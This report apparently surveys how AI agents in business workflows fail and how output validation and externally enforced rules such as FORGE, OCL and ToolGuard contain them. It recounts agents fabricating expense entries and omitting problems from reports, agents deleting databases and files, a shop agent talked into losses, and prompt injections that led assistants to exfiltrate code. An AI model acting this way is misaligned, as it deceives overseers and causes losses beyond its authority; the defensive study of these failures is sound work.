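Churchill, whose company runs its own fleet of agents, recommends that a program check a cap on calls and spending before each paid action. He also wants an agent to stop and pass the record to a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. A billing alert would probably have come too late. On Amazon's cloud, for instance, the activity log records a call within minutes, but the call's cost appears in billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). An alert on activity could catch a runaway agent sooner, but someone would still have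 to respond within the hour.

Churchill points out that adversarial testing would not have caught the fault, because no adversary was involved. Ordinary testing might have, since testers routinely feed damaged records to software, and one like this could have set off the loop before launch. The agent's access to the databases made the damage worse. If it could only have proposed corrections, the loop would still have wasted money but could not have changed live records.

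### Persuasion by customers

Customers can talk an agent into a bad deal without technical tricks. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic staff, over Slack.

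Staff talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, which others then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without doing any research. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The agent could work out a sensible policy but didn't keep to it when more customers asked for discounts.

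Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it grant requests too readily. If so, the model gives a customer's wishes too much weight relative to its employer's interests, and telling it to think longer would not necessarily fix that.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also required it to follow procedures, such as checking the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying to a request for a new product. Its prices tended to rise and its delivery estimates tended to get longer, but both became more realistic. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

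Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes, but the trial can't isolate their effect because the models and tools also changed and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The procedures were instructions in a prompt, and no program enforced them, so the trial is better evidence that a checklist prevents careless mistakes than that it holds up against a determined customer.

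Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it, as a discount would have. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots.

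Much of the generosity therefore moved from one tool to another. A company that limits discounts should also limit refunds and credits, or set one ceiling on everything a customer can receive. A checkout program could also refuse any price below cost, whatever the customer said. Anthropic did keep one firm control on spending by giving Claudius no means of paying suppliers, so the agent always had to go to a person before buying anything.

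Rules of this kind would not have caught every mistake. Both agents were ready to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Anthropic handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters for a harsher test, the reporters found ways to get free goods. Wang and colleagues record that over three weeks, customers persuaded a Claude vending agent to cut its prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, and the venture went broke.

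### Misread and invented facts

An agent can follow its instructions and still cause harm because it has a fact wrong. For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. The error resembles the one in the invoice example, but no fraudster was involved.

A practitioner writing on DZone, a site for software developers, describes an expense agent at an unnamed company. When the agent couldn't read a receipt, such as a faded or handwritten one, it filled in plausible details instead of passing the receipt to a person. The details it made up included a restaurant at the address of a parking garage. Its 340 false entries, worth just over $47,000 in total, went unnoticed for three weeks until an accountant found them during a routine reconciliation. The actual loss may have been smaller, since employees had presumably paid for meals that the unreadable receipts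 recorded.

All 340 entries would have passed a check for completeness and format. The names sounded right, the amounts were reasonable and the addresses existed. To catch the false entries, validation would have had to compare them with records the agent did not write, such as the company's payment card statements. The reconciliation worked as a detective control, but the same comparison before each reimbursement could have stopped the false entries from going through.

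Agents can also be wrong about the computer they work on. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to a Windows feature that makes one folder act as a link to another. A program that treats such a link as an ordinary folder can delete files in the folder it points to. At more than 460 files a second, a person watching the screen could have saved very little, but a program that checked where the files really were before the command ran could have stopped it.

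### Prompt injection and other deception

Attackers already use prompt injection against companies. Mandiant reports that a group called TeamPCP used it in 2026 to manipulate coding assistants and language models that scan software for security problems. The attack on the scanning models is a warning for anyone who plans to have one model check another, because a planted instruction may reach both.

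*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Mandiant security assessment in which testers manipulated an assistant that managed a company's internal code. They convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside account they controlled on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The assistant copied sensitive company code and sent it to that account.

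The transfer complied with the company's rule about where the assistant could connect, because the rule allowed connections to any GitHub account, not only the company's own. A similar rule in the accounts department would allow payment to any account at a reputable bank. A rule check has to test the fact that an attacker would change, which here is who owns the destination account.

Some hostile requests look ordinary. Wang and colleagues describe a financial-services firm whose reconciliation agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded as routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left. The wording gave the model little reason to refuse, but a program could have held the request for human review based on the number of records alone.

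Human approval is a weak safeguard when the person sees only what the agent recommends. In an intrusion that Mandiant investigated, an attacker hijacked a software developer's session with a coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended installing a package that the attacker had tampered with. After the recommendation was accepted, malicious software spread to about 100 of the company's code repositories. Mandiant advises checking each recommended package against an approved list and a cryptographic checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), neither of which depends on how convincing the recommendation sounds.

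### Incomplete reporting

Managers often decide whether to approve an agent's work based on the agent's own account of it, which can leave out problems the agent ran into. The expense agent, for example, didn't flag the receipts it couldn't read, and the entries it invented for them looked legitimate.

Suppose an agent in the accounts department can't find the purchase order for an invoice, but reports the invoice as ready to pay without mentioning that it had no order to check it against. A manager who reads only this summary has no reason to look further, and the agent decides what the summary includes.

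The application's own log of tool calls is a better source. If the log contains no successful request for the purchase order, a program can hold the payment and tell the manager why. The guard in the refund experiments by Stettler and colleagues worked on this principle.

Sometimes an agent fails to report a problem because it hasn't detected it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Lovable that wrote an access check with reversed logic that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A simple test that tried to gain access as an unauthorised user would have revealed the error, but a log of the agent's actions would not have.

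Even a complete and honest report from an agent may come too late to prevent harm. The agents at Replit and PocketOS both admitted what they had done, but only after deleting the databases.

### Matching failures to layers

The table lists the layer that acts most directly on each cause. These matches are inferences from how the failures happened, because nobody has rerun the incidents with the missing control in place.

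| Failure | Why it passes the model's reasoning | Layer that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach with a found or inherited credential | The action looks like a way to finish the job, and the credential works | Access limited to the task, under an identity of the agent's own |
| Lost instruction | The instruction is no longer in the text the model reads | Approval that a program requires before the tool runs |
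| Endless retry | Each attempt looks reasonable on its own | A cap on total calls and spending, and a forced stop when a tool keeps failing |
| Persuasion by customers | The model gives too much weight to pleasing the person who asks | Rule checks on prices and total concessions, with approval for unusual deals |
| Misread or invented fact | The false detail is plausible, and the model compares it with nothing | Validation against records the agent did not write |
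| Prompt injection or a deceptive request | The attacker's text looks like a legitimate instruction or a routine request | Rule checks on the exact destination and quantity, with approval for large transfers |
| Incomplete reporting | The model that did the work also chooses what to mention | Validation against the application's log, and tests of the finished work |

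## What do checks on the model's output catch, and what do they miss?

Validation tests whether a model's output is well formed, consistent and in agreement with source records. The weakest checks cover only the format. Stronger checks test whether the values are plausible, agree with each other and appear in the document the model read. The strongest compare the values with records that neither the model nor the document's sender wrote. Ordinary programs can do all of this if they have the records.

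### Correct format

A payment program needs certain fields, such as a supplier number, an amount and an account number. A developer describes them in a schema, which lists each field, whether it is required and what type of value it may hold. The developer can instruct the model in the prompt to follow the schema, but the model may still leave out a field or write a word where the program needs a number.

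OpenAI and Anthropic can now enforce the schema while the model writes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method, called constrained decoding. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what text may come next. After each token, the software finds which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. When the model reaches the amount, for example, it can write a digit but not the word "about". In OpenAI's test on complex schemas, a model trained to follow them did so 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

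The output can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* adds that its grammar can't enforce a minimum or maximum for a number. So the company's own code has to check the output again and reject, for example, a payment of -$48,200.

OpenAI also warns that values inside a well-formed output may be wrong. For example, constrained decoding ensures that the agent puts a number in the amount field, but not that the number is correct.

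### Well-formed but wrong

Wrong values are common even in output that follows the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in their answers with the correct one. The models nearly always followed the schema, but the highest share of correct values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Even the best models got a whole record exactly right only about half the time. The scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American"), and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could.

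AI systems have particular trouble with long documents. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems on business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50. Typical errors include leaving out rows of a long list, inventing a value for a blank field and putting a plausible value in the wrong field. The researchers work for the company whose product ranked first, which is a reason to be cautious about the ranking but not about the kinds of error.

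Another benchmark, *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* by Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), is closer to office work. Its five business tasks include extracting fields from invoices and deciding how to handle a support request. The team ran each of 300 cases three times in each of six software setups, for 5,400 runs, all on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. A program scored each output from 0 to 1 against the known answer.

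Overall, 68.4% of outputs had a valid format, and the mean quality score was 0.638. Three setups, built with the software frameworks PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy, almost always produced a valid format and scored between 0.91 and 0.94. The other three scored between 0.31 and 0.37.

This gap is weak evidence of which setup gets more facts right. If malformed outputs scored zero, as the figures suggest, then the well-formed outputs of the three weak setups scored about 0.94 on average, as high as the best setup's. There are also signs of a technical fault, because on several tasks the weak setups produced a valid format in exactly a third of runs, with three runs per case. In a smaller trial, one of them produced a valid format every time. The 68.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model gets the format wrong.

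The more useful result is how many well-formed outputs fell short of a nearly perfect score:

| Task | Well-formed outputs | Scored below 0.99 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting fields from documents | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Deciding how to handle a support request | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
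| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |
| All tasks | 3,691 | 1,290 | 35% |

Shapiro and colleagues call these outputs candidates for error because no person has reviewed them yet. A single wrong field puts an extracted record on the list, even though most of its other fields may be right. This strictness suits payments, since one wrong digit in the account number can send the whole sum to the wrong account.

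As models improve, format checks will reject fewer outputs. *VAREX* (2026), another test of document extraction, found that format failures dominate in models with fewer than about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Somewhere between two and four billion parameters, the failures shift towards misread, invented and missing values, which a format check can't detect.

### When the format forces an answer

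Enforcing a format can increase the number of wrong answers that pass a format check. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three small models on simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. When the prompt only asked for a format, 61.5% of answers were well formed, and 49.5% were well formed but wrong. When software enforced the format, every answer was well formed, and 88.9% were well formed but wrong.

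Most of that increase came from wrong answers that had previously been malformed. The share of answers that were both well formed and right fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. But a payment program would have rejected the wrong answers when they were malformed, and would accept them once they were well formed.

A second experiment found a real loss of accuracy when software enforced the output format. Ray had one small model turn 200 requests into calendar entries, either by asking for the format in the prompt or by enforcing it with software. All the entries were well formed, but 91.5% were right with the prompt and only 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A calendar program would accept that entry, just as a payment program would accept an amount six times too large.

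Ray tested only models with up to about three billion parameters, and one became more accurate under the constraint, so the result may not hold for the larger models that usually run agents. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and enforcing the format only on the final answer. Anthropic's system already does this, since its grammar does not apply to the model's thinking.

In a related problem, larger models can invent a value when a schema requires one that the source doesn't contain. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and asked what people were saying about it. In free text, GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 2% of trials. When the schema had a required field for the mood of the replies, it invented a mood in all 40 trials. When it had the option to answer "insufficient evidence", it never invented one. Anthropic's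 Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields and broke the format in all 40 trials, which is a safer failure because the receiving program can reject the output.

An accounts department creates the same problem if its schema requires a purchase order number for every invoice. When the agent can't find one, it has to make one up or break the format. The schema should allow "not found", and the payment program should hold any invoice with that value. A program still has to look up each order number in the company's records, because some models invent answers even with that option. The nine open models that Usman tested did so in 60% to 100% of trials.

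### Plausible values and agreement between fields

Range checks catch gross errors. If a supplier's invoices have never exceeded $60,000, a program can hold one for $482,000, which may have an extra zero. Many account numbers also include check digits, which a bank calculates from the other digits, so a program can detect most typing mistakes without knowing whose account it is. Neither check catches the problem with the invoice for $48,200, because the amount is ordinary and the fraudster's account is real, with correct check digits.

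Other checks compare the fields with each other. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests whether an invoice's lines add up to its total, whether the tax is consistent with the total and whether the invoice date comes before the due date. The sum check is good at catching missing rows, because if an agent skips a page of a long invoice, the lines it did extract usually won't add up to the total.

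Adding up the lines would catch the extra $5,400 if someone at the supplier swapped two digits while typing the total, because the lines would still add up to $42,800. If the mistake is in a unit price, the lines add up to $48,200 and the invoice passes. The check can also miss an entirely invented receipt, because a model can invent figures that add up.

### Agreement with the source document

The system that Răduță and colleagues describe also looks for each value in the source document, without using a language model. It first searches for an exact match. If the formatting differs, it accepts a close match with a lower score. It then checks whether the value is near an expected label, such as "Amount Due", because a matching number may be the subtotal or the invoice number. The system combines the results into a confidence score and sends documents with doubtful key fields to a person.

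A check that accepts close matches is better than asking the model how sure it is, but it is risky for money. The figures 48,200 and 42,800 contain the same six characters, so a program should require an exact match for amounts and account numbers and keep the looser test for names and addresses. Răduță and colleagues work for a company that sells such systems. Their paper explains the method, but its insurer example uses illustrative figures, so it gives no measured miss rate.

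*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a simple check that compares the invoice number an applicant entered with the number on the attached invoice. If they differ, the check prompts staff to confirm manually.

A program can only find a value if it can read the page. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026), a study of accounting checks, reports that one set of rules missed all 15 planted errors that depended on a delivery stamp, because the rules couldn't read a date with the month written as a word. An AI agent found all 15. The problem is easy to fix once someone notices it, but the check should have failed closed by sending the unreadable date to a person.

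Matching a payment to its source document catches errors that the model introduced, such as the restaurant that an expense agent invented for a receipt it couldn't read. It misses errors that were already in the document. The $48,200 and the new account number both pass because they match the invoice.

### Agreement with independent records

Accountants guard against unreliable invoices with the three-way match. Averkamp's *What is the three-way match?* describes it as comparing the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the receiving report, or goods receipt, which records what was delivered. The company prepares the order and the receipt itself, so a supplier can't change them by sending a different invoice.

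The match catches the wrong amount because the order is for $42,800. Checking the receipt also catches an invoice with the agreed price for goods that never arrived. Business software can already enforce this procedure. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes a setting that requires approval before anyone can post an invoice with discrepancies. Companies often allow small differences, but 13% would be far outside a typical margin.

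The records have to be current when the payment goes out. In one *AGIBenchmark* (2026) test, an agent has to match six invoices, and one of them stops matching when someone corrects the goods receipt to show that the company rejected some units. An agent that relied on an earlier reading would pay for the rejected units. The program also has to compare the order with everything the supplier has already billed against it. Otherwise a genuine invoice could pass the match and get paid many times.

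The three-way match doesn't catch the forged account. Purchase orders and goods receipts normally contain no bank details, so only the invoice gives an account number, and the fraudster supplied that number. If the supplier corrected the price to $42,800 and the fraudster's account stayed on the invoice, all three documents would match and the money would still go to the fraudster.

Comparing the payment with the company's supplier file, which still has the old account, would reveal the change. This works only if the file is independent of the email. If a clerk or the agent has already updated the file from the same email, the payment will match the file because both contain the fraudster's account. Similarly, if one agent can raise orders, record deliveries and enter invoices, the three-way match may compare three records that contain the same mistake. Validation therefore depends on a program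 outside the model to restrict who can change the records.

### Checks that the agent can skip

It also matters whether an agent or a program carries out the check. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example of an agent that declared a three-way match satisfied for a $45,000 invoice because the purchase order showed the same amount and had the status "approved". A three-way match also requires a goods receipt, which the agent's stated reasoning didn't mention. The same record showed that the procurement department's approval was still pending, but the agent was working from an outdated procedure that didn't require this approval for an invoice of that size. A program would have required the receipt, but with the outdated procedure it wouldn't have required procurement's approval either.

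Theodoro and Theodoro measured what happens when an agent can choose whether to use a checking program. They generated a year of accounts and tax filings for each of 30 fictional Brazilian companies. In each company's records, they planted one error that a rule could find, such as a duplicate entry, and one that required judgement, such as a personal expense in the company's books. The checking program found 28 of the 30 errors of the first kind and none of the second, for which it had no rules.

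The best agent with full results found 57.8% of each kind of error. It could run the checking program at any time, and its instructions mentioned the program, yet it missed many errors that the program would have found. The two main agents used all 60 of their tool calls without reporting anything in about 40% of runs. The researchers calculated that always running the program first and then adding the agent's findings would have cut the expected cost of missed errors and false alarms by 44% compared with the program alone. The result is exploratory because the agents could open a file containing information about the planted errors. That access probably raised the agents' scores, which strengthens the case for making the check compulsory.

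When later experiments in the same study added more rules, however, the program alone outperformed every agent. Adding an agent to these stronger rules produced 9 correct findings and 123 false alarms. It was cheaper to use the model only to transcribe scanned pages and leave the checking to the rules. The companies were synthetic, and real accounts may contain errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. Still, this division of work suits invoices well, since models are good at reading untidy documents and programs are good at comparing numbers.

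Having the model retry after a failed check may not help either. In a small trial by Shapiro and colleagues, retries roughly doubled the number of calls in the worst setup without improving its quality score. A retry may also make the output pass without resolving the underlying problem. If the program reports that the amount should be $42,800, the agent can change the number without anyone finding out why the supplier asked for more.

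### Content that a program can't judge

Some outputs can't be checked against a record because no record contains the correct value. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, discuss drug manufacturers, which must investigate each production fault, find its cause and propose a remedy. Workflow software can confirm that an agent completed each step and rated the fault as minor, major or critical, but not that the rating is right or that the remedy addresses the cause. Rombach and colleagues describe a trade-off between simple checks on the type of output, which are easy to verify but catch little, and conditions such as "the remedy addresses the root cause", which would be useful but can't be formally proven.

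Checks can catch more over time if a company studies its past mistakes and turns some judgements into rules. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, argue that this work falls to the people who build and use an application, since a model's provider can't know what counts as correct in a particular business. They add that a company with good validation may be able to replace the language model with a simpler program. This is plausible for matching invoices to orders, where the check already contains most of the logic, but less so for reading the supplier's emails.

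Suppose the supplier says the extra $5,400 is due to a rise in the price of steel. Workflow software can require the agent to record a reason for the discrepancy before the invoice moves on, and this explanation would meet that requirement. But the three matched documents don't show whether the contract allows the increase or whether the company should accept it.

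## How do rules enforced outside the model work, and how well?

Validation compares a value with a record of what it should be. A rule check determines whether the company allows an action, which can depend on facts that aren't in any invoice or purchase order, such as whether anyone has phoned the supplier. A program outside the model applies the rule, so the rule still applies if the agent misreads it or loses it from its context window.

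### From tool call to verdict

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a program of this kind called FORGE. It treats the agent as an untrusted component that might request anything, and it makes no attempt to work out why the agent made a request. When the agent proposes a payment, FORGE goes through five steps:

1. It intercepts the tool call. FORGE wraps the function that the agent's software uses to run tools, so the payment waits while FORGE decides.
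2. It gathers facts. Some describe the request, such as the amount and the account number. Others identify the user the agent is working for, which FORGE verifies from a credential. The rest come from a record of earlier messages, tool calls and results, which shows what may have influenced the request.
3. It evaluates the rules against these facts. The rules are in Datalog, a logical language that computer scientists developed for querying databases. Evaluation always finishes, and the same facts always give the same verdict.
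4. It combines the results. If any rule denies the payment, FORGE blocks it, even if other rules allow it. If at least one rule allows the payment and none denies it, the payment goes ahead. If no rule applies, the company's chosen default decides. For payments the default should be refusal, so that the check fails closed.
5. It returns the reason for a refusal to the agent, which can then correct the request or try something else.

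Because denials override permissions, a company can add a prohibition without rewriting its permissions. A rule can override a model's classification in the same way. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide for software developers, a model classifies a user's message as safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The program keeps the model's reasoning, so an auditor can see that the model and the rule gave different results.

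FORGE needs the record of earlier events because some violations consist of steps that are harmless on their own. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Together, these steps may leak confidential data. A list of permitted tools can't detect the combination because it doesn't include what the agent did before. A FORGE rule can block an outgoing email if both confidential data and untrusted text may have influenced it. Nobody can see exactly which messages influenced a model's output, so FORGE counts everything in the conversation as an influence, which makes it block too much rather than too little.

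### A rule for the invoice

To deal with the new bank account, the company could write this rule:

```
Deny the payment if
    the supplier's account has changed in the last 30 days, and
    no call-back to the supplier confirming this account is on record.
```

An account counts as changed if it differs from the one in the supplier file, or if someone altered the file within the 30 days. The second condition covers cases where a clerk has already updated the file based on the fraudster's email.

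When the agent proposes to pay $48,200 into the new account, the program blocks the payment because the account has changed and nobody has recorded a call-back. It returns that reason to the agent, which can then pass the invoice to an employee, who rings the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived. If the supplier hasn't changed banks, the fraud fails. If it has, the employee records the confirmation and the payment passes this rule, although a separate rule against paying more than the purchase order would still block the extra $5,400.

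The protection now depends on who can create a call-back record. In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues required agents to get approval before consulting a US government database of drug labels. Without FORGE, agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unapproved request went through, and the agents still answered every question correctly. But the refusal message included an instruction to call a registration tool repeatedly until it granted approval. That was reasonable for testing whether agents recover from a refusal, but it would be a poor way to confirm a bank account, because if the agent can record a call-back itself, the rule checks only whether the agent says one took place.

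The record also has to name the new account and be later than the change. Otherwise, a call last spring about a different account would satisfy the rule. FORGE can express such conditions. In a demonstration, Palumbo and colleagues blocked a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit, so it couldn't publish edits made after the scans. Their rules for an airline agent are looser. The agent needs the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking, but the customer can give it at any earlier point in the conversation, and it doesn't have to refer to that booking. The agent could therefore make one change after the customer agreed to a different one.

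### Results on customer-service tasks

The airline rules come from a larger experiment with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers who want to change bookings, return goods or get refunds. Palumbo and colleagues translated the benchmark's written policies into several dozen rules each for the airline and a retailer. They ran 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each with three models, with and without FORGE. Every prompt included the written policy, so the comparison measures what enforcement adds to instructions.

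Results on this benchmark use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass^4 is stricter because the agent must succeed in all four trials.

| Tasks and model | pass^1, prompt only | pass^1, with FORGE | pass^4, prompt only | pass^4, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
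| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Airline, all three | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail, all three | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The airline gain comes from the tasks where FORGE intervened. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of an airline task and a model. In those 33, the success rate was 38.6% without FORGE and 69.7% with it. In the other 117, it was 84.8% either way.

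This breakdown also suggests that Gemini's decline was due to chance, because FORGE blocked Gemini on only two airline tasks and its results got worse on the 48 tasks where FORGE blocked nothing. Chance probably also explains some of GPT-5.2's large gain, since its pass^4 rose from 51.6% to 64.5% on tasks where FORGE never blocked it.

Agents usually still completed the task after FORGE blocked a tool call. FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and 52 of those 68 still succeeded. In retail, it blocked 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 trials, and 108 of the 131 succeeded. The blocked calls were mostly ordinary office mistakes, such as trying to cancel bookings that didn't qualify, add bags nobody had asked for, or send refunds to the wrong place. FORGE also added little delay, as its median decision took less than a millisecond and average running time rose by less than 7%.

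The success rates don't directly measure compliance, because tau2-bench mainly grades the final state of the company's database. An agent can break a rule along the way and still get full marks. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail trials without FORGE in which the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of them got full marks.

### Results against prompt injection

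Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. In each arrangement, they did 485 ordinary runs and 4,745 attacked runs with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the arrangements below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. This reminder had already cut the share of successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1%.

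| Defence added to the reminder | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model chooses which tools to allow | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, rules on the source of each detail | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The strictest policy would be useless in an accounts department, where every invoice is text from outside the company. The policy in the third row allows or blocks an action based on where its details came from. For example, an agent that has read untrusted text can send money only to a destination that appears in the user's request or in another trusted source, such as a list the company maintains. In the invoice example, this policy would reject the new account number because it appears only in the supplier's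 email.

Most of the remaining 0.9% of attacks did no damage. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts them, even when FORGE blocks every attempt. Excluding those cases, 10 of the 4,745 attacks (0.2%) succeeded. In all ten, the agent's final answer contained the name of the attacker's hotel. Writing an answer requires no tool call, so FORGE had nothing to intercept.

With this protection, ordinary task success fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, so the agent lost about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The agent also had much more trouble recovering from refusals than on tau2-bench. Of 151 ordinary runs with a refusal, only 36 succeeded. A likely reason is that tau2-bench's customer-service rules usually blocked a mistake that had a correct alternative. If a user asks an agent to follow instructions in a document, a rule that treats the document as untrusted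 may leave no other way to finish the task.

A newer model would probably resist more of the attacks without help, so FORGE would add less protection. It might also lose fewer tasks, but this experiment can't show that. A company can reduce the number of lost tasks by keeping good records. If the supplier file contains the right account for nearly every invoice, a rule that relies on the file will rarely block a genuine payment.

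### When the rules cover only part of the policy

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar program, OCL, and tests it on agents that negotiate sales. The paper's two main experiments gave very different results, for reasons that are useful to anyone writing rules.

In the earlier experiment, a seller agent running on GPT-5.4-mini faced 50 simulated buyers who tried to cheat it, for example by demanding absurdly low prices or asking for private data. The rules set a minimum and a maximum price, limited the seller to its role, and banned certain words connected with passwords and bank details. Without OCL, 94% of negotiations ended in a deal, but only 12% ended in a valid deal, meaning one reached without breaking any rule. With OCL, 96% ended in a valid deal and no violation took effect, but the seller's average reward, roughly the price above its minimum,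 fell from 27.0 to 18.4.

Much of the improvement came from OCL repairing proposals after rejecting them. If the seller offers a price below the minimum, OCL substitutes the minimum and checks the new offer. In a separate run with another model, Qwen-plus, blocking alone produced valid deals in 60% of negotiations, while blocking and repairing produced them in 94%. Putting the policy in the seller's prompt produced valid deals in 2%, no better than the 6% with no control.

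Shi and colleagues also compared OCL with ToolGuard, an IBM system that turns a written policy into code that runs before each tool call. Both systems prevented every violation, but the scoring program tested the same conditions they enforced, so this result mainly confirms that they worked as designed. OCL reached valid deals in 88% of negotiations and ToolGuard in 92%, a difference that could be due to chance.

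The later experiment tested how much harm gets past the rules when the policy is broader than the rules. Fixed rules alone left violations in 57.0% of adversarial episodes. Three things had changed:

- The researchers told the seller to be vulnerable. Its prompt instructed it to accept payment outside the official platform and to go along with attempts to change its role.
- The fixed rules on privacy were narrower. They blocked an actual card number or password, but not a promise to send one.
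- A language model judged each of the seller's messages against a broader policy, which also prohibited such promises and payments outside the platform.

The 57.0% therefore shows that a program can enforce its rules perfectly and still leave a large part of the policy unenforced. It does not estimate how often an ordinary seller would break the rules.

OCL can learn new rules from violations. A model looks at a violation and proposes a rule, which OCL tests on a few adversarial and ordinary conversations before adopting it. Of 26 groups of proposed rules, three passed, all about privacy. Adding these three cut violations from 57.0% to 31.1% of adversarial episodes, with no false blocks in ordinary ones. Adding a rule from each of the 26 groups cut violations slightly further, to 28.9%, but 13.3% of ordinary episodes had a false block. The 13.3% is a rough estimate because it represents 6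 of 45 episodes and varied from zero to 26.7% between repeats.

Unlike FORGE's rules, learned rules of this kind rely on a language model to decide whether a message matches them. They can catch a vague promise that a list of banned words would miss, but they bring back some of the uncertainty that rules are meant to remove. The fixed rules still took priority, since a learned rule could never relax one.

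A learned rule works better when it concerns something a program can look up. In a separate test on stock purchasing, Shi and colleagues added a rule against ordering a product while an earlier order for it from the same supplier was undelivered. Duplicate orders fell from 12 of 12 risky cases to none, and all 12 normal orders still went through. A similar rule in the accounts department would stop a second payment for the same invoice.

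### Errors in writing the rules

Companies have written policies, but someone has to turn them into rules that a program can apply. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how ToolGuard automates this work. A model first finds the passages of the policy that apply to each tool. It then writes examples of requests that follow or break the policy, turns them into tests, and writes code until the code passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts.

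Both stages produced errors. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages on average and did worse when the researchers padded the policy with irrelevant text. GPT-4.1 wrote code that passed 82% of human-written tests, or 75% when it worked from the automatically selected passages. Newer models would probably do better, but a missed passage is hard to notice because it leaves no faulty code to find.

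Even with these imperfect rules, ToolGuard raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asked for something against the policy. The share of tasks completed in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. When the researchers instead had the agent reconsider the policy before every action, that share reached only 27.3%.

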